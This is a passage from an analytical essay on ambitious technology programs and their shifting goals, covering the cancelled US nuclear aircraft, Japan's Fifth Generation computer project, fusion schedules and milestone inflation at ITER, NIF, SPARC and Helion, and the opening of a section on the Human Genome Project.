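On 28 March 1961, Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* proposed ending work on both engines and the airframe. He said a militarily useful nuclear aircraft was still a very remote prospect after nearly 15 years of work. Cancelling the project would save $35 million in the coming year, plus the $1 billion or more still needed for a first flight. The Atomic Energy Commission would continue research on reactors and heat-resistant materials. GE publicly disputed both the cost and the claim that a useful airplane was remote, according to a newspaper report quoted in the Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011).

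Many people in the program blamed its failure on unsteady support. The Joint Committee complained of indecision at high levels and of rivalry between the Air Force and the Navy. GAO concluded that such a complex program needed some stability in its objectives to reach its goal efficiently, and the Defense Department agreed. The Commission also had a legitimate grievance. In 1959 its advisers judged that the direct cycle was ready for an experimental airplane, but the Defense Department then decided that it had no use for that reactor. Aviation Week (1963) reported that GAO had blamed the program's failure on constant reviews and changes of direction. This went further than the audit, which had not examined whether the changes were justified.

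Technical trouble caused some of the instability. The government dropped the supersonic bomber in 1956 because designers found that the available materials would make it heavier than planned and shorten its supersonic dash. The Air Force told GAO that the goal kept changing because officials repeatedly weighed what seemed achievable against what the military needed. A fixed goal would not have made the reactor lighter, although steadier funding for reactor materials might have brought a solution sooner.

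Advocates of flying a nuclear-powered airplane early argued reasonably that aviation advances step by step and that the first airplane of a new type always performs poorly. With steady funding, GE probably could have put an experimental airplane in the air by the mid-1960s, but its use to the Air Force was much less clear. Charles Wilson, defense secretary from 1953 to 1957, said that even if everything had gone perfectly, "it still would have been a bum airplane." York expected no useful military capability before about 1970, and a Defense Department study found no substantial advantage over chemically fueled aircraft.

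By 1961 the military also had better ways to threaten distant targets. In the message that ended the program, Kennedy asked for ten more Polaris submarines, bringing the total to 29, and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The submarines ran on nuclear power and could carry heavy shields because the water supported their weight. They could stay hidden for long periods with their missiles ready, which gave the country much of what it had wanted from the airplane.

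The most lasting technical result was Oak Ridge's work on molten-salt fuel. The program cancelled a larger successor to the Aircraft Reactor Experiment in 1957, but the laboratory later adapted the fuel for power stations, where weight matters much less. Its Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment ran from 1965 to 1969, and a small Chinese reactor that also uses liquid fuel began operating in 2023. Molten-salt reactors are not yet an established source of commercial electricity.

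## How the Fifth Generation computer project committed to one approach for ten years

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project kept to one idea from 1982 until it ended in 1993, whereas the nuclear aircraft program worked through eight objectives in nine years. The Japanese project's leaders believed that future computers should operate by logical deduction, with many processors sharing the work. The project's machines reached the low end of their target speed range but could do little of what Japan had announced in 1981, such as hold a conversation.

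### What Japan promised

In 1979 a committee of Japanese academics, officials and computer executives, run by the computing institute JIPDEC, began planning computers for the 1990s. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981) described machines that would learn, answer questions, translate, and understand speech, pictures and everyday language. It predicted that their intelligence would "approach that of a human being" and that prototypes would be ready in 1990. The committee also saw signs that such computers could make farming and fishing productive enough for Japan to feed itself.

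The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also wanted to answer the complaint that Japan only copied foreign computers. In 1982 it founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which borrowed most of its researchers from eight companies. According to Kahaner, the plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for parts of the system and three for a complete prototype. MITI paid about 8 billion yen for the first stage, 22 billion for the second and 21 billion for the third, plus 3.6 billion for an extra year.

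The target for the prototype was much narrower than the committee's vision. It specified the number of processors and their combined speed, but set no standard for conversation or translation. By August 1984 the project had also sharply cut its work on vision, speech and translation, as Laws reported in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1984), and the government had halved the funding planned for the second stage. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's research director, said he would have found it hard to spend the 100 billion yen in the original proposals anyway.

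People abroad expected more from the project. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry. They suggested uses such as increasing the catch of fishing fleets. In an interview with Ahl (1984), *Progress on the project*, Fuchi said such results were unrealistic within ten years. Reporters also confused the project with a separate Japanese program to build supercomputers, as Gaines noted in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*. In 1989, the Los Angeles Times article *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* still called the Fifth Generation project a multibillion-dollar effort, although it cost about $400 million.

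Bibel's complaint that the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's final targets is only partly fair. Foreign writers exaggerated the budget and how soon the applications would arrive, but the Japanese committee's own report described a talking machine with nearly human intelligence.

### The bet on logic

The committee had listed six kinds of machine to investigate, only one of them for logic programming. ICOT made that machine the basis of nearly everything. Ueda's *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018) calls it the "central working hypothesis".

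In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by deduction. Suppose a program contains these four lines:

- Hana is a parent of Ken.
- Hana is a parent of Yuki.
- Yuki is a parent of Mai.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y, and Y is a parent of Z.

A user asks who Hana's grandchildren are. The computer matches the question to the rule, so it needs a child of Hana who also has a child. It tries Ken, finds no child listed for him, goes back, tries Yuki and finds Mai. Programmers call going back "backtracking". If each successful match counts as one inference, the answer takes four inferences, one from matching the rule and three from matching facts. A machine that makes 100 million inferences per second could answer 25 million such questions per second.

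ICOT expected deduction to suit parallel machines because the rules don't require the computer to check Ken before Yuki, so two processors could check both at once. Processors can also split up the conditions within a rule. If a pension rule requires someone to be over 65 and to live in Japan, one processor can check the age while another checks the address. Ideally, the computer would divide up the work itself, and the programmer would only have to state the rules.

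ICOT began with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, but had trouble making it run in parallel. Prolog's backtracking is hard to manage when many processors work at once, because undoing one guess can disrupt work that depends on it. Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist visiting ICOT, developed a language without backtracking. Kazunori Ueda then designed a simpler one, which became the core of ICOT's main language, KL1.

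Each rule in these languages starts with a test. The computer commits to the first rule whose test succeeds and discards the alternatives. In the family example, a program that committed to Ken would fail without trying Yuki, so the programmer has to write out the search.

Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's planners, considered Ueda's language its most important achievement. But *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a later history, judges that the switch sacrificed an essential part of Prolog's elegance and usefulness. David Warren, who wrote the first Prolog compiler, objected that programmers now had to work out the parallelism themselves. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, he argued that this was a heavy burden for the complex reasoning programs ICOT cared about most. He had a stake, since his own group was building a system that kept Prolog's search. But groups in Sweden and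 Texas also ran full Prolog in parallel without extra work by the programmer, so ICOT had a workable alternative.

### What ICOT delivered

| Planned in 1981 | Position by 1992 |
|---|---|
| Understanding speech and images | Work cut back in 1984 |
| Translation | Cut back in 1984; not directly part of the project by 1987 |
| Conversation in everyday language | Experimental programs; no longer the main goal by 1989 |
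| Reasoning with expert knowledge | Test systems for law, genetics and writing programs |
| A prototype with 1,000 processors | 512 in the largest machine; about 1,000 in all machines together |
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | Just over 100 million |

When the project began, the best Prolog systems made about 40,000 inferences per second, according to Warren. ICOT reached 100 million per second with 512 processors, which was about 2,500 times faster. Most of that gain came from using many processors, since each one made only about 200,000 inferences per second, or five times the original speed. The comparison somewhat overstates ICOT's gain, because an inference in KL1 does less than one in Prolog.

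The machines were good at problems they could split into many separate pieces. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* reported programs running dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. The most impressive result came from a theorem-proving program. Mark Stickel, an American specialist who spent nine months at ICOT, wrote in *Report on ICOT* (1992) that it solved an open problem in mathematics in three hours on 256 processors, a job that would have taken one processor about a month.

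### Why speed did not bring the promised abilities

JIPDEC's report gave three reasons why artificial intelligence research had produced so few practical systems: researchers lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, computers were designed for arithmetic, and preparing all the necessary data and programs took a lot of work. JIPDEC considered slow computers the most serious obstacle. For language and vision, supplying the necessary knowledge turned out to be at least as hard as making computers faster.

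An experiment that Fuchi described in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) illustrates why faster computers alone could not resolve ambiguous sentences. Researchers compared two programs that work out the grammatical structure of English sentences. On the same computer, the older program took 112.5 seconds to analyze a 21-word sentence, and the newer one took 1.75 seconds. The sentence had five possible structures. Its closing phrase, "in the context of a dialogue", could describe how some annotations provide information or how part of a system interprets an expression. A computer a thousand times faster would find the same five structures in about two milliseconds, but it would still need information about the subject to choose the one the writer meant.

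Speed also helps less than one might expect when a program searches through combinations. If there are ten options at each step, looking one step further takes ten times as much work, so a machine 2,500 times faster can look only about three steps further in the same time.

Computers eventually became able to converse and translate well by using neural networks, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text instead of following rules written by experts. These networks need far more computing power than ICOT ever had, so the committee was right that the computers of 1981 were too slow, but it was wrong to expect that faster deduction would be enough.

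Even the lead in speed did not last. By 1992, Warren wrote, ordinary commercial processors already matched ICOT's early single-processor machines at logic programming. He thought commercial parallel computers might come close to ICOT's newest machines if they ran the same software. Stickel argued that a company selling a general-purpose chip to a mass market can afford to keep improving it until it overtakes a specialized one. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, roughly the rate at which ICOT's own single processors improved, a specialized machine that starts five times faster loses its lead in about three and a half years.

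ICOT's software also had few potential users, because large KL1 programs needed ICOT's own machines. From 1993, MITI paid for two more years of work to move the software to computers running Unix, a widely used operating system. The companies that had lent researchers to the project were not waiting for its results. In 1984 a Fujitsu official said the project would produce technology for the 1990s, but that his company needed products sooner.

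### Basic research with a delivery date

In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign researchers to evaluate the project in front of MITI officials. Most of them worked on logic programming and wanted ICOT to continue. Shapiro (1992), one of them, called his fellow speakers the "Logic Programming Mafia" and compared the event to psychological warfare against the officials. He concluded that ICOT had reached its technical goals and shown that its approach was practical, but not that it was clearly superior. He blamed this partly on the applications, which ICOT had developed in an artificial setting instead of with people who needed them.

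Warren considered the project a success overall, but thought its fixed stages and promised hardware were better suited to developing an industrial product than to ten years of basic research. ICOT said it had planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, so that it could learn from the results. Both accounts are plausible, because ICOT changed its language and many of its plans but never reconsidered logic programming or the decision to build special hardware. The budget cuts made a change of course less likely by leaving less money to explore other approaches.

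The project's defenders also pointed to the people it trained. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, counted around 100 young engineers, while Bibel wrote of hundreds, probably because he included researchers at companies and universities. Most ICOT staff returned to their companies after about three years. Warren admired this as a way to spread knowledge but thought it hurt the research, because ICOT kept losing experienced people and could not choose most of their replacements.

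Fuchi had defended the project as basic research from early on. He told Ahl in 1984 that companies could handle short-term benefits by themselves, and that he had long been skeptical of artificial intelligence. But the 1981 report had justified the project by the problems it would solve in the 1990s, and Fuchi had chaired one of the committees behind it. Critics therefore had good reason to judge the project by more than its scientific papers, though this doesn't show that Fuchi misled anyone, since dozens of people with different hopes worked on the report.

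### The programs it provoked

The announcement alarmed governments and companies abroad. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. *Strategic Computing* (2002), by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, recounts that DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, expected Congress to pay for applications more readily than for general research.

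DARPA's schedule for these applications depended on breakthroughs that nobody had made yet. Its planners estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need a computer capable of 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when the fastest conventional machines managed 30 to 40 million. The computer also had to fit inside the vehicle, and researchers had to write vision software that could make use of it. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road near Denver, at first at walking pace and later at about 10 kilometres per hour. But shadows and changing light interfered with its vision system, and DARPA ended the demonstrations a few years later.

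Unlike ICOT, DARPA funded several competing parallel computer designs, which protected it against choosing the wrong hardware. One of them, the Butterfly, was among the commercial machines that Warren thought might rival ICOT's. But the vehicle still depended on advances in vision that no choice of computer could guarantee.

Britain's Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990, spread its money over many joint projects between companies and universities. It produced useful research but did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Fifth Generation project, bought 80 percent of ICL, Britain's main computer maker.

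In the United States, more than 20 companies backed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Texas, whose research centre was far larger than ICOT, according to the ICL Technical Journal (1987). MCC's best-known project, Cyc, was based on the belief that computers lacked common sense more than speed. From 1984 its staff wrote down everyday facts and rules for computers to reason with. They and their successors eventually entered millions of these, but Cyc never became able to converse fluently either.

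## Why fusion's dates move and its milestones change meaning

The Fifth Generation project closed after eleven years, but governments have funded fusion research since the early 1950s, long enough for its planners to set dates, miss them and set new ones. Meanwhile, the experiments have improved greatly. Judging the record requires knowing what funding each plan assumed and what each milestone measured.

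### Temperature, density and time

Fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei join. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which requires temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. A solid wall would cool the plasma on contact, but a magnetic field can hold it away because charged particles spiral along the field instead of crossing it. The tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets, has done this best.

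The plasma must also be dense enough for nuclei to meet, and it must hold its heat. Physicists measure how well it does so by the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain the Lawson criterion, which relates these three quantities to the energy a plasma yields. Multiplying them gives the triple product:

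density × temperature × confinement time

At ignition, a plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating. A tokamak could reach ignition with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a temperature of about 170 million degrees and a confinement time of two seconds. Such a plasma is about 250,000 times less dense than air, which is why it has to hold its heat for so long.

Fusion gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel to heat it. With deuterium and tritium, about a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma and heats it, while fast neutrons carry off the rest. In a steady plasma, that fifth plus the outside heating must replace the heat that leaks away. If the fusion power is P, the outside heating is P/Q and the leak is P/Q + P/5. At ignition the leak is only P/5. At a fixed temperature, the share of the ignition triple product needed for a given Q is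 therefore

(P/5) ÷ (P/Q + P/5) = Q ÷ (Q + 5)

This is one sixth for Q = 1 and two thirds for Q = 10, so a machine that reaches Q = 1 needs only four times the triple product to reach Q = 10.

### A plan with five speeds

*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a 1976 plan from the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration, set out five schedules, called Logics, for reaching a demonstration power plant. The plan's dates explicitly depended on funding.

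| Schedule | Pace | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | No total |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

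By these figures, a smaller yearly budget would save nothing overall and would mainly keep the laboratories running longer before they had a plant. The planners also wrote that the date depended heavily on how optimistic one was about the physics, and they scheduled reviews at which the government could wait or switch designs. If the tokamak performed worse than hoped, for example, a plant using a different magnetic arrangement might follow in 2004 or 2007.

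The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* called for an engineering test device by 1990, as the U.S. Code (2010) records, and a working demonstration plant before the end of the century. Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980) reported that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious. After President Carter signed the Act, a senior fusion official at the department praised the "remarkable consensus" behind it.

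The Act set goals but left funding to yearly budgets, and oil prices soon fell. A new plan from the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) described fusion as "a future energy option". Nobody built the engineering device or the demonstration plant. Like SDI, the program continued with a smaller goal.

### ITER's four schedules

ITER, a tokamak that thirty-five nations are building in southern France, is the next big step after the tokamaks of the 1980s. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. The members signed the agreement in 2006 and began construction in 2010.

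| Schedule of | First operation | Deuterium–tritium operation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | About 2020 | About €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | About €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more, with no new total |

The cost estimates are rough because members contribute mainly finished parts, which each country prices in its own way. Gizmodo, citing press estimates, put the total at more than $22 billion, four times the first estimate.

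Between 2006, when ITER's members signed the agreement, and 2024, the planned date for deuterium–tritium operation moved back by about nineteen years. After eighteen years of work, these main experiments were slightly further off than at the signing.

The dates for first operation are harder to compare. Until 2024 the main milestone was "first plasma", a brief, low-power test after which workers would partly dismantle the machine to install the remaining parts. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* puts the planned plasma current for that test at 100 kiloamperes. The new schedule skips the test and starts with a more complete machine, which is to run at up to 15 megaamperes, or 150 times as much. ITER (2024) therefore emphasizes the dates of other milestones, such as full magnetic energy, which slipped by three years, and operation with deuterium alone, which stayed at about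 2035.

ITER has a good technical case for this change, since first plasma was to be a short test that would have taught physicists little. Its director general, Pietro Barabaschi, said so at the time, calling first plasma "really rather symbolic", according to *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. But for more than a decade, ITER had measured its progress by the percentage of work completed toward first plasma. Its managers had chosen an easy result as their main milestone and played it down only after they missed it. The deuterium–tritium date is the better guide because its meaning has hardly changed.

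In his slides, Alain Becoulet, a senior ITER official, blamed the latest delay on late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". Some sections of the vacuum vessel did not match well enough to weld, and cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. Physics World also reported that the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. Barabaschi (2025) wrote in a conference paper that ITER's council had broadly approved the new schedule. It had also approved costs through 2028, provided the member governments agree.

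### Always thirty years away?

Dina (2026), in *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, repeats the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* puts the figure at 20 years. Some prominent forecasts make it possible to check whether the joke is accurate.

| Forecast made | What was due | Due date | Years away |
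|---|---|---|---|
| 1955, by the physicist Homi Bhabha | A method of controlling fusion | About 1975 | 20 |
| 1976, US plan (Logic III) | Demonstration plant | 1998 | 22 |
| 1980, US Act | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | 20 |
| 1990, US advisory committee | Demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 |
| 2003, US advisory committee | Demonstration plant | About 2038 | 35 |
| 2021, US Department of Energy report | Pilot plant | 2040 | 19 |

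As the joke implies, none of the dates on this list that have passed brought the promised result, but the predicted wait has changed. It grew to 35 years after the American budget shrank and fell again when private investors arrived, and some companies now promise electricity within a few years. Part of the recent drop comes from an easier target, since a pilot plant is a smaller project than a demonstration plant. The forecasts listed here are well-known official ones, not a systematic sample.

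### Was it the money?

Defenders of fusion research answer the joke by pointing to the 1976 plan, which warned that a practical fusion plant might never exist without growing budgets. The budgets did not grow. Federal spending kept up with Logic II, the slowest schedule that led to a plant, for only the first few years. Spending peaked in 1984 at roughly $470 million, or about $300 million in 1978 dollars, against the $413 million that Logic II called for. By 1990 it had fallen to between a quarter and a third of what the schedule required. In 1986 the government finished a $372 million fusion machine at Livermore and shut it down without running it.

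A forecast that depends on funding is not wrong if the funding never comes. The physics also advanced on a reduced budget, with the triple product of the best magnetic machines rising by a factor of ten thousand or more between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) updated their plots of the triple product and Q in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. No tokamak has clearly beaten the best results of the 1990s, which defenders reasonably attribute to the lack of a bigger machine.

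But the fusion machines that were funded also fell short. Under the 1976 plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton was to start in mid-1981. It started in December 1982, a modest delay, but did not run on a full deuterium–tritium mixture until 1993. Its designers had hoped for a Q of about 1, but it reached less than 0.3.

Turbulence caused much of the trouble. Small swirls in the plasma carry heat to the edge much faster than particle collisions would, and in the early 1980s physicists found that the more they heated a tokamak, the worse it held its heat. In 1982 a German team accidentally discovered a way of running the plasma, now called H-mode, that roughly doubles the confinement time. Without it, ITER would have to be considerably larger. The planners of 1976 could not have allowed for either the problem or its partial remedy in their schedule.

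Tokamaks are also prone to instabilities. In the worst kind, a disruption, the current in the plasma collapses within thousandths of a second and throws heat and mechanical force onto the walls. A small experiment survives this easily, but a power plant might need months of repairs.

The shortage of money probably mattered most for materials. Fast neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion gradually damage whatever surrounds the plasma, and a power plant's walls would have to withstand far more of them than any experiment has produced. The most expensive supporting facility in the 1976 plan was a $500 million reactor for testing materials and engineering, and nobody has built one like it. Plants would also have to make their own tritium, which barely exists in nature and decays by half every 12 years. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American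 that the industry had yet to address such problems seriously.

The planners almost certainly underestimated costs as well. They budgeted $800 million (just under $4 billion in 2024 dollars) to build and equip an experimental reactor that would produce net electricity. ITER costs more than five times as much and will generate no electricity. Part of the difference comes from dividing the work among so many countries. But in the RAND study of process plants, estimates made during research averaged about half the final cost, and fusion in 1976 was at an earlier stage than any of those plants. Even if Congress had fully funded Logic III, the program would probably have needed more money by the late 1980s.

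Underfunding is a good explanation of why the United States had no demonstration plant in 1998 or 2000, but it does not explain why machines with firm funding were late or missed their targets. A rising triple product also cannot show whether fusion will be profitable. Wurzel and Hsu themselves call the Lawson criterion "only one of many equally important factors" in whether a design becomes commercially viable.

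### From heat to electricity

A power plant has to generate more electricity than it uses, and Q leaves out two losses on the way. Heating systems deliver only part of the electricity they draw to the plasma, and generators turn only part of the resulting heat back into electricity. In a simplified plant,

electrical gain ≈ generating efficiency × heating efficiency × (Q + 1)

The 1 is there because the energy used to heat the plasma also ends up as heat that the generator can use. Suppose both efficiencies are 40 percent and Q is 10. The plant draws 100 megawatts of electricity and delivers 40 to the plasma, which releases 400 megawatts of fusion power. The generator receives 440 megawatts of heat and makes 176 megawatts of electricity:

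0.4 × 0.4 × (10 + 1) = 1.76

To produce as much electricity as the heating system uses, the plant needs

Q = 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.4) − 1 ≈ 5.3

At Q = 1, often called breakeven, the plant would recover only 32 percent of the electricity used to heat the plasma. It must also run its magnets, refrigerators and pumps, so it needs a higher Q than heating alone would require.

World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June* reports that ITER may need about 300 megawatts of electricity for those other loads, on top of its plasma heating. If ITER had a generator with 40 percent efficiency, its 550 megawatts of heat would yield 220 megawatts of electricity, less than those other loads alone. A plant designed to sell power would waste less than ITER, which is an experiment. But officials and journalists used to say ITER would produce ten times the power it consumed, a ratio that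 counts only the power that reaches the plasma. ITER corrected its website in 2017 after the journalist Steven Krivit complained.

### Four kinds of breakeven

Milestone inflation means presenting an easier or redefined milestone as the kind of progress first promised. Fusion is especially open to it because researchers use "breakeven" for the point at which any of several different ratios passes 1.

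| Breakeven | Output counted | Input counted | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Fusion power a deuterium plasma would have made with tritium added | Heating power | 1.25 at Japan's JT-60 in 1998 |
| Fuel | Fusion energy | Energy the fuel absorbed | Above 1 at the National Ignition Facility in 2013 |
| Scientific | Fusion energy | Heating energy delivered to the plasma or target | 1.54 at the National Ignition Facility in 2022 |
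| Electrical | Electricity generated | Electricity drawn | Nobody has reached 1 |

JT-60 never used tritium, so its Q of 1.25 was an extrapolation. The highest Q that any tokamak has measured directly is about 0.67. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England briefly reached it in 1997, producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. By the triple product formula, ITER's target of Q = 10 requires a triple product between five and six times JET's.

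JET's later records were for total energy. It released 59 megajoules of fusion energy over five seconds in 2021 and 69 megajoules in 2023, beating its 1997 record of 22 megajoules, but the average Q in the 2021 pulse was only 0.33. A reader of the headlines could easily have thought that JET had moved closer to breakeven. The results were still valuable to ITER, because JET had by then lined its walls with the metals that ITER planned to use and could hold the plasma steady for longer.

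The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Livermore, uses a different method. Its 192 laser beams crush a tiny capsule of fuel to enormous density, and the fuel burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart. The government built NIF mainly for research on nuclear weapons. It opened in 2009, seven years late and at about three times its original cost. The laboratory aimed to achieve ignition, which here meant getting more energy from fusion than the laser delivered to the target, by the end of September 2012. By then, the best shots had yielded well under 1 percent of the energy the laser delivered.

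In 2013 some press reports announced that NIF had passed breakeven. Its researchers had shown that fusion released more energy than the fuel absorbed, but most of the laser's energy never reaches the fuel. The best of these shots yielded about 17 kilojoules from a 1.9-megajoule laser pulse, or about 1 percent of the laser's energy. The researchers explained this distinction in their paper, but the press reports obscured it by using the word "breakeven".

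On 5 December 2022, NIF met its original goal, ten years later than promised. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15, a gain of 1.54. This gain was measured the same way as in the original goal, so the milestone was not inflated. By April 2025 the laboratory had raised the gain to about 4.

NIF's result looks much smaller as a step toward power stations. The laser drew about 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver 2.05 megajoules, so the fusion energy released was about 1 percent of the electricity drawn. With that laser and a 40 percent efficient generator, electrical breakeven would require a gain of about 365. Modern lasers could be much more efficient, since NIF's design dates from the 1990s and nobody tried to make it efficient. At 10 percent laser efficiency, the gain needed falls to 24. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF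 fires about once a day.

### SPARC

Private companies now set the most ambitious dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. Its magnets use a newer superconductor that allows much stronger fields, so SPARC can be far smaller than ITER. In 2021 the company planned to have it running by 2025.

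That date has moved by about two years. In August 2025, Particle.news' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises $863 Million From Google, Nvidia and Others* reported that the company expected to turn SPARC on in 2026 and reach Q = 1 in 2027. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that first plasma would come in 2027. In July, according to Fusion Energy Base, chief executive Bob Mumgaard said that SPARC was about 80 percent built and that construction would finish in early to mid-2027.

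The trade magazine ENR had put the figure at 65 percent at the time of the 2025 funding round. It rose 15 percentage points in about eleven months, and at that pace completion would come in the autumn of 2027. These percentages are rough, and final assembly may go faster or slower than the rest. But operators also have to raise the power gradually after the first plasma, so Q = 1 before the end of 2027 looks optimistic.

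*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article on the company's own blog, makes a fair case that its SPARC machine will eventually produce net fusion energy. Reviewers' main doubt had been whether the magnets would work. CFS tested a large prototype in 2021 and has since tested 13 of the 18 production magnets SPARC needs. It designed SPARC for a Q above 10, which leaves a wide margin over the goal of Q = 1, and it can try for that goal either in H-mode or at full magnetic field without H-mode. SPARC has not yet produced a plasma, though, and it will not generate electricity, which CFS has left to its first power plant, ARC.

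### Helion

Helion, based in Washington State, promised electricity much sooner. It fires two rings of plasma into each other, compresses them with magnets and recovers electricity directly as the plasma pushes back against the magnetic field. In November 2021, Helion (2021) announced a $500 million investment round led by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It said its seventh prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Investors agreed to provide up to $1.7 billion more if Helion reached performance milestones.

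In early 2026 Helion said that Polaris had heated plasma to 150 million degrees and produced fusion from deuterium and tritium, but it has published no result showing net electricity. It has also changed the goal. On its page *Converting fusion energy into electricity*, Helion now says that "net" was not as clear a term as it had intended, and that Polaris is meant to "demonstrate electricity from fusion". This new goal requires only that some of the electricity returning to the machine came from fusion.

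Suppose a pulse uses 50 megajoules, about what Polaris can store, and the machine recovers 95 percent of it, as Helion hopes. Fusion must then add more than the 2.5 megajoules lost to produce net electricity. If it added only half a megajoule, the machine would end the pulse 2 megajoules short and still meet the new goal. This is a nearly pure case of milestone inflation, because the original promise was clear enough and the new one is easier. Efficient recovery would let Helion break even at a much lower Q than a plant that boils water, which makes the original promise less outlandish than it sounds.

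Helion has also become less specific about what its first power plant, Orion, will do in 2028. In 2023 the company signed a contract to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts, with penalties if it fails to deliver. The plant was to open in 2028 and reach full power after about a year. As late as July 2025, according to S&P Global, Helion said it was on track to begin providing electricity by 2028. In September 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company had removed that prediction from its website and now promised only "initial operations" in 2028, without defining them. Jackie Siebens, its public affairs director, had told a conference that summer that "in no universe" would Orion reach 50 megawatts in 2028. Her remark drew attention, although the original plan already allowed about a year after opening to reach full power. The more important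 change is that Helion no longer says publicly that Orion will supply any electricity in 2028.

Several physicists doubt that Orion can work at all. John Slough, a Helion co-founder who has left the company, expects the plasmas to merge so violently that they lose their magnetic field before enough fusion takes place. Karl Lackner, of Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, and his colleagues argue that the electrons will draw heat from the fuel nuclei faster than Helion assumes. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he described himself as a pessimist about fusion companies in general. Helion replies that its critics use outdated models, and that its pulses end before the instabilities can grow or the fuel can cool. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because, as Carter pointed out,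 Helion publishes very little data.

Investors are still backing Helion, which raised another $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028. Neither company will say whether a plant that is connected but supplies no power would meet that requirement.

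## How the Human Genome Project met its target and missed its medical promises

The Human Genome Project's main product was a list of about three billion chemical letters, and anyone could check how many of them were in the public database. The project therefore had less room to redefine its milestones than fusion programs did, because "breakeven" had several definitions. The project finished the list in April 2003, two and a half years early and under budget. But the transformation of medicine that scientists and politicians had promised has so far reached relatively few patients.

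### Reading three billion letters

A genome is the full set of an organism's DNA, a long molecule built from four chemical units that biologists write as letters. Sequencing means reading the order of those units. Francis Collins, who directed the US government's genome institute (NHGRI), wrote in *Shattuck Lecture — Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999) that Congress first paid for planning in 1988 and that the planners allowed 15 years for the work.

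Before sequencing human DNA on a large scale, the project concentrated on maps, which mark known points along the DNA so researchers can tell where a fragment belongs. An international group published one of these maps a year early, with four to six times the planned detail. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals*, unexpected progress led the project in 1993 to revise its first five-year plan, which covered 1990 to 1995. Researchers practised sequencing on bacteria and yeast, then began small-scale trials on human DNA in 1996. In 1998 the project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003.

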